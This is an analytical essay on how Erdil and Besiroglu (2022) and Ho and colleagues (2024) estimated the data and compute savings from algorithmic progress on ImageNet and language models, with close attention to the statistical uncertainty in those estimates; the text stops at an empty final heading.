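# How fast algorithms cut the data needed to train ImageNet models

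## How the study separates savings of data from savings of compute

Algorithmic progress in machine learning means that a newer method gets the same result from fewer resources, or a better result from the same ones. For an image classifier, the main resources are training images and computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to measure the savings of each separately, using published results on one benchmark, ImageNet.

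ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Most researchers test their classifiers on a part of it, ImageNet-1k, which comes from an annual competition that began in 2010. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes of object, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

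A network normally sees each training image many times. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition and turned computer vision towards deep learning, went through the training set roughly 90 times. Each pass requires arithmetic operations, and the total number performed during training is the training compute. Researchers use fitted formulas called scaling laws to describe how a model's error falls as its size, data or training compute grows.

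Compute-augmenting progress is algorithmic improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with fewer training operations. Data-augmenting progress lets a model reach the same performance with fewer distinct training examples. If an old method needs 1.28 million images to reach some accuracy and a new one needs 640,000, the new method has doubled the effective data.

"Data-augmenting progress" is easily confused with "data augmentation", the practice of training on altered copies of images. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained on random patches of each photograph and their mirror images. This enlarged their training set 2,048-fold, though they point out that the copies are highly interdependent. They still had only about 1.2 million photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu count only the original photographs as data, so a better way of making altered copies could show up in their results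 as data-augmenting progress.

### One accuracy target, followed over time

The best-known earlier measurement covered only compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how many operations later networks needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They mostly ran existing open-source versions of those networks, with little tuning, and counted operations until each network matched the AlexNet they had trained themselves. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have given an 11-fold saving over the same period.

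Hernandez and Brown also split the 44-fold gain into two factors: EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes over the training set and half as many operations per pass. They call the drop in passes "data efficiency", but EfficientNet-b0 learned from the same photographs as AlexNet, going through them 4 times instead of 90. OpenAI, which published the work, also ruled out training images from outside ImageNet when it invited other researchers to submit better results. The 44-fold figure therefore doesn't show whether a newer network could have managed with fewer photographs.

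The measured gain depends on some small choices. The original network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that stopping there would have cut the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Smoothing the later networks' learning-rate schedules often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main objection concerns the target itself. If the target is easy, a little extra compute gets an old network there, and better algorithms look unimportant. If it is hard, the old network may need an absurd amount of compute, and algorithms appear to explain nearly everything. To illustrate the problem they estimated how quickly the compute requirement halves at five different targets:

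| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time for compute |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

They conclude from this that the measured pace can vary by around a factor of ten. This holds across the whole table, but nearly all of the variation comes from the 88% target. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown had also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months instead of 16.

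The odd result at 88% arises because limited data caps the accuracy a network can reach. The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted (set out below) implies that a network trained only on the ImageNet-1k images cannot exceed about 86% accuracy with the algorithms of 2012, or about 88% with those of 2022, however much compute it uses. Near that ceiling, the required compute rises steeply, so raising the ceiling slightly saves an enormous amount of compute. The formula also implies that data-augmenting progress accounts for about a twentieth of the fall in the logarithm of required compute between 2012 and 2022 at a 60% target, and about a third at 84%. A compute measurement with a demanding target therefore partly measures data savings. The 88% row is at or beyond the limit of what the formula allows, so I would not rely on it.

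Other measures of progress also depend on the target, including in language modelling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it, and compared the compute each needed to reach a given loss (a measure of error, so lower is better). The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a loss of 3.4 and 29 times less at a loss of 2.5. They also show that progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and non-existent against another.

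### A formula with two places for progress

Fitting one formula to many models with different accuracies avoids the need for a fixed target. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) had done a simple version of this in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They related ImageNet error to compute and a time trend, and found that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. But a single time trend expresses all progress as savings of compute, so it cannot show that some of the progress reduced the number of images needed.

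Erdil and Besiroglu let time act in two places. Their formula uses the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Leaving out random noise, it is:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

P is top-1 accuracy. C is the sum of the compute terms, and D is the sum of the data terms. Each sum has an intercept, a term that grows with the calendar year, and a term for the logarithm of the resource. Erdil and Besiroglu express both resources as multiples of AlexNet's, which they put at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and 1.28 million images. AlexNet's compute and data therefore both equal 1, and their logarithms are zero. The year term is also zero in 2012, so only the intercepts remain for AlexNet in that year.

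The study can separate the two kinds of savings because its model multiplies σ(C) by σ(D). Neither factor can exceed 1, so each limits the accuracy that the other can deliver. A network with abundant compute and few images has σ(C) close to 1, which makes its accuracy roughly σ(D). Using data better therefore raises its accuracy, while using compute better does almost nothing. The reverse holds for a network with plenty of images and little compute. So if accuracy rose quickly over the years among models short of compute, and slowly among models short of images, the fit assigns most of the progress to better use of compute (α_year) and little to better use of data (β_year). Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model does predict considerably faster improvement where compute was the bottleneck.

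The year term in D has an exact translation into images. One can rewrite the last two terms of D as

β_data × log(data × e^((β_year/β_data) × (year − 2012)))

and the expression inside the logarithm is the effective data. Each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the dataset by e^(β_year/β_data). The data-halving time comes from the same ratio of coefficients, and its uncertainty interval includes no progress at all.

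This makes the strong assumption that the multiplier is the same every year and at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate estimate for each year but had too few models, and they warn against reading their result as evidence that the pace was constant. There is also reason to doubt that one multiplier fits all scales, because in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues the gain from a better architecture grew with compute. Those experiments concern language models and compute, however, so they don't show that data savings on ImageNet behave the same way.

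The formula may look arbitrary, but it is close to an ordinary scaling law. When x is large, σ(x) is approximately 1 − e⁻ˣ. Substituting this for both factors and dropping the small product of the two error terms gives

1 − P ≈ A × compute^(−α_compute) + B × data^(−β_data)

where A = e^(−α₁ − α_year × (year − 2012)) and B = e^(−β₁ − β_year × (year − 2012)). The error is a sum of two parts, one that shrinks with more compute and one that shrinks with more data, and both A and B fall over time if algorithms improve. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted a similar sum to language models in 2022, with the size of the model in the place of compute and with A and B constant. The approximation is good only for accurate models. At AlexNet's level it gives an error of 58%, where the full formula gives 39%.

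As compute and data grow without limit, the accuracy given by the formula approaches 100%, which is too high. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, and Krizhevsky and colleagues point to two, labelled "grille" and "cherry", whose intended subject is unclear. This overestimate probably matters little across the range of models in the dataset, but it would matter for anyone extrapolating to nearly perfect classifiers.

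### The 124 models and the priors

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset that Thompson and colleagues had gathered from research papers and benchmark listings, which gave them 124 models. They took at most three top models from each paper. They excluded re-implementations of earlier models, partly because they found the reported performance unreliable and partly because an old design can benefit from newer software libraries. They also excluded models designed by automated architecture search, reasoning that these probably scale differently. These exclusions make the dataset quite different from Hernandez and Brown's evidence, which consisted mainly of re-implementations and whose record-holder, EfficientNet, came from architecture search.

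Few papers report their training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate it. Where they could, they counted operations:

training compute = 3 × operations to process one image × passes × images

The factor of 3 is there because a network first computes its guess and then works backwards to adjust itself, and the backward step takes about twice as much compute as the first. Otherwise the study estimated compute from the training time, the number of chips and their speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

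The study measures data by the number of distinct images, so repeated passes over the same images add only to compute. Ten passes over one million images use as much compute as one pass over ten million, but only a tenth of the data. A method that needs fewer passes is therefore compute-augmenting in this study, even though Hernandez and Brown would have called it data-efficient. Adding new images while keeping the number of passes fixed increases both data and compute.

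With only 124 models, the coefficients for data were hard to estimate precisely. Erdil and Besiroglu checked this with a bootstrap, refitting the statistical model on many random resamples of the dataset to see how much the estimates varied. Under plain maximum likelihood, about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for data scaling. The likelihood also had several separate peaks, far apart but about equally good, so the fit could settle on the wrong one.

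To address this, Erdil and Besiroglu gave every parameter a prior, a bell curve centred on zero that penalises values far from it. The formula gives the intercepts a variance of 1 and the year and resource coefficients a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3), but a sentence beside it contradicts this by describing the intercepts as having the narrower priors. They chose the widths by cross-validation, predicting each model from the others. If the formula is right, a standard deviation of 0.3 is wide compared with the coefficients, which mostly came out below 0.2, so the priors rule out extreme values without determining the result. They still pull the estimates towards zero, and a β_year of zero would mean no data-augmenting progress. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the alternative was a simpler model, but it is hard to build a realistic one that still lets algorithms reduce the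 need for both data and compute.

### AlexNet with the algorithms of 2022

The percentages in this worked example are calculated from the paper's point estimates and ignore all uncertainty; Erdil and Besiroglu do not report them. The estimates are α₁ = 0.889 and α_year = 0.159 for compute, and β₁ = 1.783 and β_year = 0.019 for data. The resource coefficients, 0.154 for compute and 0.063 for data, do not affect the calculation because the logarithms of AlexNet's inputs are zero.

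In 2012, then, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783. The logistic function turns these into 0.709 and 0.856, and their product is an accuracy of 61%. Ten years of progress add 1.59 to C but only 0.19 to D. The table keeps AlexNet's compute and images fixed and changes only the algorithms:

| Algorithms | Compute factor | Data factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 for both | 0.709 | 0.856 | 61% |
| 2022 for data only | 0.709 | 0.878 | 62% |
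| 2022 for compute only | 0.923 | 0.856 | 79% |
| 2022 for both | 0.923 | 0.878 | 81% |

The starting value is about right. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-1 accuracy of 59% (40.7% error) for a single network and 63% (36.7% error) for an average of seven networks. Erdil and Besiroglu quote the 63%, which is slightly awkward for a study of data because two of the seven networks were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of some 15 million images, and the count of 1.28 million images leaves those out.

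Nearly all of the 20-point gain in accuracy comes from the increase in the compute factor. Better use of data adds 1.6 points if it comes before the compute improvement and 2.0 points if it comes after, because the two factors are multiplied. In 2012 the compute factor was lower than the data factor and limited accuracy more. With the algorithms of 2022 the data factor is lower, and unlimited compute would raise accuracy only from 81% to 88%. Going further would take more photographs or algorithms that use data better.

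## The data-halving estimate and its uncertainty

The estimate for better use of data depends on two coefficients: β_year, the yearly improvement in the data term, and β_data, the effect of having more images. Erdil and Besiroglu report them with their counterparts for compute:

| Coefficient | Estimate | Standard error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year, data term (β_year) | 0.019 | 0.034 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
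| Images (β_data) | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.038 to 0.089 |
| Year, compute term (α_year) | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| Compute (α_compute) | 0.154 | 0.045 | 0.075 to 0.229 |

The interval for β_data lies entirely above zero, which is clear evidence that more images raise accuracy. The evidence that methods got better at using images is much weaker, because the standard error of β_year is nearly twice the estimate and its interval includes zero.

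A negative β_year would mean that newer methods need more images than older ones to reach the same accuracy. This could happen because, as Erdil and Besiroglu point out, researchers who are scaling up have reason to adopt algorithms that do better at large scale even if those algorithms do worse with little data. β_year measures the net effect of everything that researchers changed.

The paper's table labels these as 95% intervals, but the text beside it calls them 90%. If the text is right, true 95% intervals would be wider. The reported intervals come from only 100 bootstrap resamples, so the endpoints of a 95% interval depend largely on the two or three most extreme results on each side.

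### From coefficients to a halving time

Dividing β_year by β_data gives the yearly growth rate of effective data. Erdil and Besiroglu put this rate at 37.64% a year, with a 95% interval of −46.95% to 134.46%. They give no data-halving time, but it follows from the same two coefficients:

data-halving time = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

The coefficients in the table give a halving time of 0.693 × 0.063 / 0.019 = 2.3 years, or about 28 months. The reported rate gives 0.693 / 0.3764 = 1.84 years, or about 22 months. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because coefficients that round to 0.019 and 0.063 have a ratio of at most about 31%. Perhaps the 37.64% is an average over the bootstrap resamples, which would generally differ from the ratio of the two point estimates, but the paper doesn't explain it. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval, so "roughly two years" is a fair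 central estimate.

The 22-month figure comes from reading 37.64% as a logarithmic rate, which means that effective data grows by a factor of e^0.3764, or about 1.46, each year. Read as an ordinary percentage, it would give a halving time of 26 months. The compute results show that the logarithmic reading is right. Erdil and Besiroglu report that effective compute grows by 100.96% a year and doubles every 8.95 months. A logarithmic rate of 1.0096 gives a doubling time of 8.2 months, which is close to their figure, while an ordinary growth rate of 100.96% gives 12 months. For the fast end of the compute interval, 215.18%, they report 3.55 months. The logarithmic reading gives 3.9 months and the ordinary one 7.2. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from the research organisation where both men worked, restates the compute estimate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a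 year, which is a factor of 2.5, or a doubling every nine months.

Read in this way, the interval for data covers very different histories:

| Yearly rate | Images needed for fixed performance | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 134.46% (upper end) | halve every 6 months | 690,000 times fewer |
| 37.64% (reported estimate) | halve every 22 months | 43 times fewer |
| 0% | stay the same | none |
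| −46.95% (lower end) | double every 18 months | 110 times more |

The upper end of the range cannot describe the whole decade. It would reduce the data needed from ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training photographs to two, for a task with 1,000 classes. The fitted formula allows this because it applies the same yearly multiplier at every scale. The lower end is also hard to believe as a ten-year trend, though not absurd in the same way.

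### Why the halving time has no upper limit

The interval excludes all nonzero halving times between −18 and 6 months, so writing it as a range of "−18 to 6 months" would be wrong.

The reason is that the halving time grows without limit as β_year approaches zero. With β_data at 0.063, a β_year of 0.019 gives a halving time of 28 months, 0.005 gives nearly 9 years, and 0.001 gives 44 years. At zero, the number of images needed doesn't change. Just below zero, it doubles very slowly, every 44 years for a β_year of −0.001. The interval therefore includes every halving time longer than about 6 months, no change, and every doubling time longer than about 18 months.

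This is a general problem with ratios. A ratio has finite confidence limits at both ends only if its denominator differs significantly from zero (Franz, 2007, *Ratios*). The yearly rate has two finite limits because the interval for its denominator, β_data, excludes zero. The halving time does not, because the interval for its denominator, β_year, includes zero.

More resampling would not solve the problem. A standard bootstrap always produces finite limits, and Franz warns that any method that does so can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level for ratios. Averaging the halving times from many resamples, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for compute, would not work either, because resamples with β_year close to zero would contribute enormous values with the same sign as β_year. The compute figure largely avoids this because the interval for α_year stays above zero. For data, the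 uncertainty should be reported for the rate rather than the halving time.

### How much of the accuracy gain came from using data better

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute only a small part of the improvement in accuracy to the halving of data needs every two years. They used Shapley values to divide the gain between pairs of well-known networks among its causes. This method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the contribution of each. In the AlexNet example, better use of data added 1.6 or 2.0 points depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 1.8 points, or about 9% of the total gain.

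Between real networks, larger datasets and compute budgets also take a share. In the table below, ResNeXt-101 is a successor of ResNet-50, while BiT-L and ViT-e are later, larger networks that learned from far more photographs. These four of the paper's eleven comparisons include the highest and lowest shares for both kinds of algorithmic progress:

| Comparison | Fall in error (points) | Better use of data | Better use of compute | More images | More compute |
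|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 24.0 | 5.9% | 64.7% | none | 29.3% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 5.6% | 36.0% | 14.8% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 13.8 | 6.4% | 27.7% | 25.0% | 40.9% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 6.6 | 4.4% | 20.5% | 25.4% | 49.8% |

Across all eleven comparisons, data-augmenting progress explains 4.4% to 6.4% of the gain in accuracy, and compute-augmenting progress explains 20.5% to 64.7%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, data-augmenting progress accounts for 5.6% of the gain, or only 1.5 points of accuracy. Where the newer network was trained on more images, the extra images contributed two to six times as much as data-augmenting progress. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation with accuracy converted to log-odds, which stretches differences near 100%, and the share explained by data-augmenting progress barely changed (4.5% to 6.8%).

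Compute-augmenting progress was 2.7 times as fast as data-augmenting progress, but it accounted for 4 to 11 times as much of the gain in accuracy. The ratios differ because the rates are measured in operations or images, while the shares are measured in accuracy, and extra images added little accuracy. Under the fitted formula, doubling AlexNet's compute would raise its accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling its images would add only 0.4 points. A method that doubles effective data has the same small effect as doubling the images, so it can save many images but improve accuracy only slightly.

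Someone who has few images and wants to know how many a modern method would save needs the rate. The share describes the history of these particular networks, which mostly had a lot of data relative to their compute, so a 5% share doesn't mean that better methods hardly help when images are scarce.

The range of 4.4% to 6.4% shows how the share varies between pairs of networks when every coefficient stays at its point estimate, so it is not a margin of error. For AlexNet with its original resources, moving β_year alone from one end of its interval to the other changes the contribution of data-augmenting progress from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 6.5. This check is rough, because the other coefficients would also change in a real refit, but it shows that the share is far less certain than the narrow range suggests.

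### Where the uncertainty comes from

The biggest problem is that training data varies little across the models in the dataset. One of the two authors, answering readers' questions about the paper, wrote that more than half of the models had the same training set, ImageNet-1k, which made the statistical model "highly uncertain about the dataset side of things". For those models the logarithm of data is zero, so they provide almost no information about β_data. They help estimate β_year, but only through the subtle difference between improvement at low and at high compute.

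Nearly all of the fit's information about larger datasets therefore comes from the remaining models. Those in the paper's comparisons (BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e) are also newer than the others and used more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of data, compute and algorithms. An old method trained on a huge dataset, or a new method trained on a tiny one, would be much more informative. The same author said that a more diverse set of models would help substantially, and warned against using the formula to predict how models with unusual combinations of data, compute and algorithms would perform.

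The extra images also usually came from a bigger, more varied collection, which researchers use to pretrain the network before fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1k. As the author acknowledged, this is not the same as having more ImageNet photographs, although the makers of some larger collections, such as ImageNet-21k, deliberately kept them similar. He and his co-author tried to allow for the difference with a "transfer exponent" between datasets, but this model was no better than the simpler one, so they kept counting all images equally. If a pretraining image is less useful than an ImageNet photograph, counting them equally makes additional data look less useful than it is, which lowers the estimate of β_data and would exaggerate the yearly rate.

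Because β_data is small, dividing by it also magnifies errors. The standard error of β_year is smaller than that of α_year (0.034 against 0.045), but an error of 0.01 in β_year changes the yearly rate for data by 16 percentage points, while the same error in α_year changes the rate for compute by only 6.5. The halving time also depends on β_data, ranging from 17 to 39 months across that coefficient's interval if β_year stays at 0.019.

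The likelihood has several peaks, which adds to the uncertainty. Depending on the version of the model, 2% to 5% of the resamples landed on a peak other than the main one. With 100 resamples, that is about as many as determine the ends of the interval. Erdil and Besiroglu report that their priors removed this behaviour, but they still describe the parameter distributions as highly skewed with more than one peak, and call the standard errors unreliable, so the numbers in the first table are best taken as rough guides.

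Resampling cannot correct for bias that comes from researchers' own choices. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, considers the case where some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year. If those laboratories also use more data, the fit attributes some of their success to the data, so it overestimates β_data and underestimates the rate of progress. If their better methods instead lead them to use less data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill derived this for language models but argues that it applies to almost all attempts to infer algorithmic progress from past results. The direction of the bias on ImageNet is unknown, and the interval of −47% to 134% does not account for it.

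Few researchers were trying to save images. The author who replied to readers observed that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, and that there was little incentive to make algorithms work really well with small budgets of compute or data. He thought this would make models look more limited by compute and data than they need to be. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, told TIME that lack of data had not been a bottleneck to AI progress before (Henshall 2023, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*). The ImageNet record therefore mostly shows how much data researchers saved while pursuing higher accuracy, and they might have saved more if that had been their goal.

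One bias probably runs in the opposite direction. The same author suspected that some progress on ImageNet came from adapting models to that benchmark, which the study would count as algorithmic progress even though it wouldn't help much elsewhere. He thought ImageNet-1k was a bad benchmark for vision models, but better benchmarks were too recent to have results for older models.

### "No detectable progress" and "no progress"

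Erdil and Besiroglu write that algorithmic improvements had "no discernible net effect on expanding effective data budgets", which leaves open the possibility of an effect they could not detect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 common misinterpretations, including the belief that a non-significant result shows the absence of an effect. They add that in a small study, noise can hide even a large effect. That warning applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's study, which had 124 models, most of them trained on the same images.

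To support a claim of no progress, the study would have to rule out every rate large enough to matter. This is the idea behind equivalence testing, which Halsey (2025) recommends in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* as one way to show that a meaningful effect is absent. If halving data needs once in ten years, a rate of 7% a year, is too slow to matter, the interval would have to lie entirely between −7% and 7%. The actual interval is 13 times as wide as that range.

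The same caution applies to the claim that compute-augmenting progress was faster. It probably was, since the central estimates are 101% a year for compute and 38% for data. However, the interval for compute runs from 25% to 215% and overlaps most of the interval for data. The two intervals are about equally wide, so the study did not measure the compute rate much more precisely in absolute terms. The compute interval excludes zero because its central estimate is higher. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are equal, but the paper gives no interval for the difference between them, so it is hard to say how confident to be that compute-augmenting progress was faster.

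Little of this uncertainty reached a wider audience. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the compute interval of 4 to 25 months and warns that its curves of the compute and data needed to match well-known networks are model predictions that may extend beyond the model's valid range. It also states that more than 75% of algorithmic progress was compute-augmenting and a minority data-augmenting, but gives no interval for either share. In the TIME article, Henshall explains that better algorithms reduce the compute or data needed to get the same results. The text accompanying the charts repeats the nine-month figure and the "more than three quarters" without intervals, and does not mention that the data savings were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

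## Estimates from past language models

Language models suit a study of data savings better than ImageNet classifiers do, because their training sets vary far more in size. Early developers often trained on one small benchmark, while later ones used much of the web. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) applied the ImageNet method to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its coefficients imply that the data needed halved about every nine months. That is much faster than the roughly two years for ImageNet, but the estimate is hardly more certain.

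A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The usual published score, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss. Ho and colleagues collected perplexities on the Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles. They took most of these from papers and tested 25 models themselves.

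### Parameters take the place of compute

The language study starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in place of compute. With progress over time added, it is:

L = A × N^(−α_param) × e^(−α_year × t) + B × D^(−β_data) × e^(−β_year × t)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training set and t the number of years since a reference year. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second from having too little data. A and B differ between benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues also included a constant for the loss that no model can avoid, but Ho and colleagues left it out because they could not estimate it well.

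The halving time for data is ln 2 × β_data / β_year, as for ImageNet, and the halving time for parameters is ln 2 × α_param / α_year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the sum of the rates for parameters and data.

### Nine months in the preprint, under seven in the final version

Ho and colleagues released a preprint in March 2024 and a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. The coefficients changed in between:

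| Coefficient | Preprint (95% interval) | NeurIPS version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Year, data term (β_year) | 0.036 (−0.002 to 0.080) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |
| Dataset size (β_data) | 0.040 (0.023 to 0.062) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| Year, parameter term (α_year) | 0.004 (−0.058 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) |
| Parameters (α_param) | 0.068 (0.045 to 0.127) | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) |

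The preprint's figures give a data-halving time of 0.693 × 0.040 / 0.036 = 0.77 years, or about 9 months. The halving time for parameters is 0.693 × 0.068 / 0.004, or about 12 years. Together, the two rates imply that the compute needed halves every 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report.

In the NeurIPS version, the data-halving time falls to 6.6 months and progress on parameters disappears. Ho and colleagues explain that they rechecked their data and corrected errors, and that the changes were well within the uncertainty they had already reported. Still, over ten years, the earlier version's halving time of 9.2 months would cut the data needed about 8,000-fold, while a halving time of 6.6 months would cut it about 300,000-fold.

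In the preprint, neither year coefficient differs significantly from zero, so the interval for the halving time of data has no upper limit, just as on ImageNet. The NeurIPS version still describes both coefficients as not significant at the 5% level, although its 90% interval for β_year lies above zero. These can both be true, because a 95% interval would be wider and could include zero. The estimate is 1.7 times its standard error, so the evidence for data-augmenting progress is somewhat stronger than in the preprint but still not strong.

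### Why the fit cannot separate data from parameters

The combined estimate for compute is much more precise, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months in the preprint. Ho and colleagues explain that the errors in α_year and β_year are negatively correlated, so bootstrap resamples that give a high α_year tend to give a low β_year.

For the smallest model and dataset in the reference year, the preprint's fit puts the parameter term at about 2.5 and the data term at about 2.2. With the published coefficients, better methods initially lower the loss by 0.088 a year. If α_year is raised to 0.030 and β_year lowered to 0.006, both within their intervals, the loss still falls by 0.088 a year, but the data-halving time rises from 9 months to 4.6 years. The compute-halving time changes much less, from 9 to 14 months. Many different splits between data and parameters produce nearly the same fall in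 loss, so the published scores mainly show how fast the loss fell.

Other checks confirm that the split is fragile. When Ho and colleagues kept all the models from each paper and allowed for the correlation between them, the resulting coefficients gave a data-halving time of 16 months in the preprint and 2.8 months in the NeurIPS version. The NeurIPS version also ranks alternative formulas by how well they predict models left out of the fit. A formula with no data-augmenting progress comes directly behind the preferred one and ahead of the matching formula with no progress on parameters.

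Anson Ho, the first author, later called the split "pretty weak evidence" in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gains to parameters instead, while the compute result was much more stable.

### Counting repeated passes

The estimates above count each token in the training set once, however often the model sees it. Ho and colleagues also tried counting every token seen during training, so that ten passes over a text count as ten times the data. A third version counts repeated passes but gives later ones less weight. The data-halving times in this table follow from the published coefficients, while the compute figures are the reported medians:

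| Version and definition of data | Data-halving time | Compute-halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, dataset size | 9.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Preprint, tokens seen | 2.7 months | 3.5 months |
| NeurIPS, dataset size | 6.6 months | 6.1 months |
| NeurIPS, tokens seen | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| NeurIPS, tokens seen with diminishing returns | 3.0 months | 3.4 months |

Counting tokens seen makes data savings look about three times as fast. It also makes α_year negative, so newer methods appear to need more parameters than older ones. This is why compute improves more slowly than data in those rows. The preprint's halving time of 2.7 months cannot hold for a whole decade, because it would cut the data needed by a factor of tens of trillions.

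The change of definition may not be the main reason for the shift. These fits leave out roughly 90 to 100 models whose papers do not report the number of passes. When Ho and colleagues instead assumed a single pass for those models, the preprint's compute estimate was 9.1 months, close to the original 8.4. In the NeurIPS version, the same assumption gave 1.7 months, with an interval that includes no progress.

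Dataset size is the better definition for measuring how much distinct text a method needs. Ho and colleagues also distrust the count of tokens seen, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the dataset and repetition brings diminishing returns.

### Why data seems to matter more than on ImageNet

In the preprint, data-augmenting progress accounts for about 94% of the growth in effective compute. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms eased shortages of compute more than shortages of data. The two studies divide progress differently, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

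Suppose a new method lets a language model of the same size learn equally well from half the tokens, which also halves the training compute. In the language formula, the whole gain counts as better use of data, because the number of parameters has not changed. In the ImageNet formula, it would count as a doubling of both effective compute and effective data.

Converting the preprint's estimates to the ImageNet categories removes the reversal. Effective compute still grows slightly faster than effective data, at logarithmic rates of 96% and 90% a year. The ImageNet rates were 101% for compute and 38% for data. The conversion assumes a constant number of passes over the data, because 6 × N × D gives the true compute only if D counts every token seen, including repeats.

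The studies differ mainly in the data rate, which is 90% in one and 38% in the other. Given the intervals, this is weak evidence that language modelling improved faster.

### Better text or better use of text

A model may need fewer tokens because the training method improved or because the tokens are of higher quality. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot separate these two causes. It treats a carefully chosen page and a page of spam as equal if they have the same length, so any gain from choosing better pages adds to β_year. This is the most important objection to the data estimate, because it would remain even if the halving time were known exactly.

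They give the example of a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to its training data, while keeping the total amount of data fixed, lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Their main estimate is that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so changing the text had the same effect as nearly four years of progress.

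Part of that gain comes from training on text that resembles the test. Ho and colleagues checked for this by refitting the formula to the roughly 85% of models that were trained on a benchmark's training text but not on its test text. The new coefficients give a data-halving time of 7.2 months, close to the main result. This makes it less likely that exposure to the benchmark produced the trend, but improvements in the rest of the training text could still have contributed.

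In an essay shared online as *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, Beren Millidge argues more broadly that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all progress that compute does not explain. Anson Ho largely agrees in his own essay and attributes most of the gains to better data, including synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. He is not certain, because some studies that try to exclude models trained this way still find very fast progress. The 2024 study excluded distilled models, so distillation cannot explain much of its nine-month estimate.

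Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with combinations of training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest scale they tried, 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text cut the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent.

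On a logarithmic scale, better text therefore accounts for about two thirds of those gains. If the same were true of the preprint's data rate, better methods alone would halve data needs about every 27 months instead of every 9. This is only an illustration, since Patel and Han measured compute savings over a different period and on different tests. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that better data probably improves benchmark results and applications but not perplexity, which would make its share of the gains in the 2024 study smaller. The GPT-3 example shows that better data can also improve perplexity substantially, at least when the added text resembles the test.

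### Differences between laboratories

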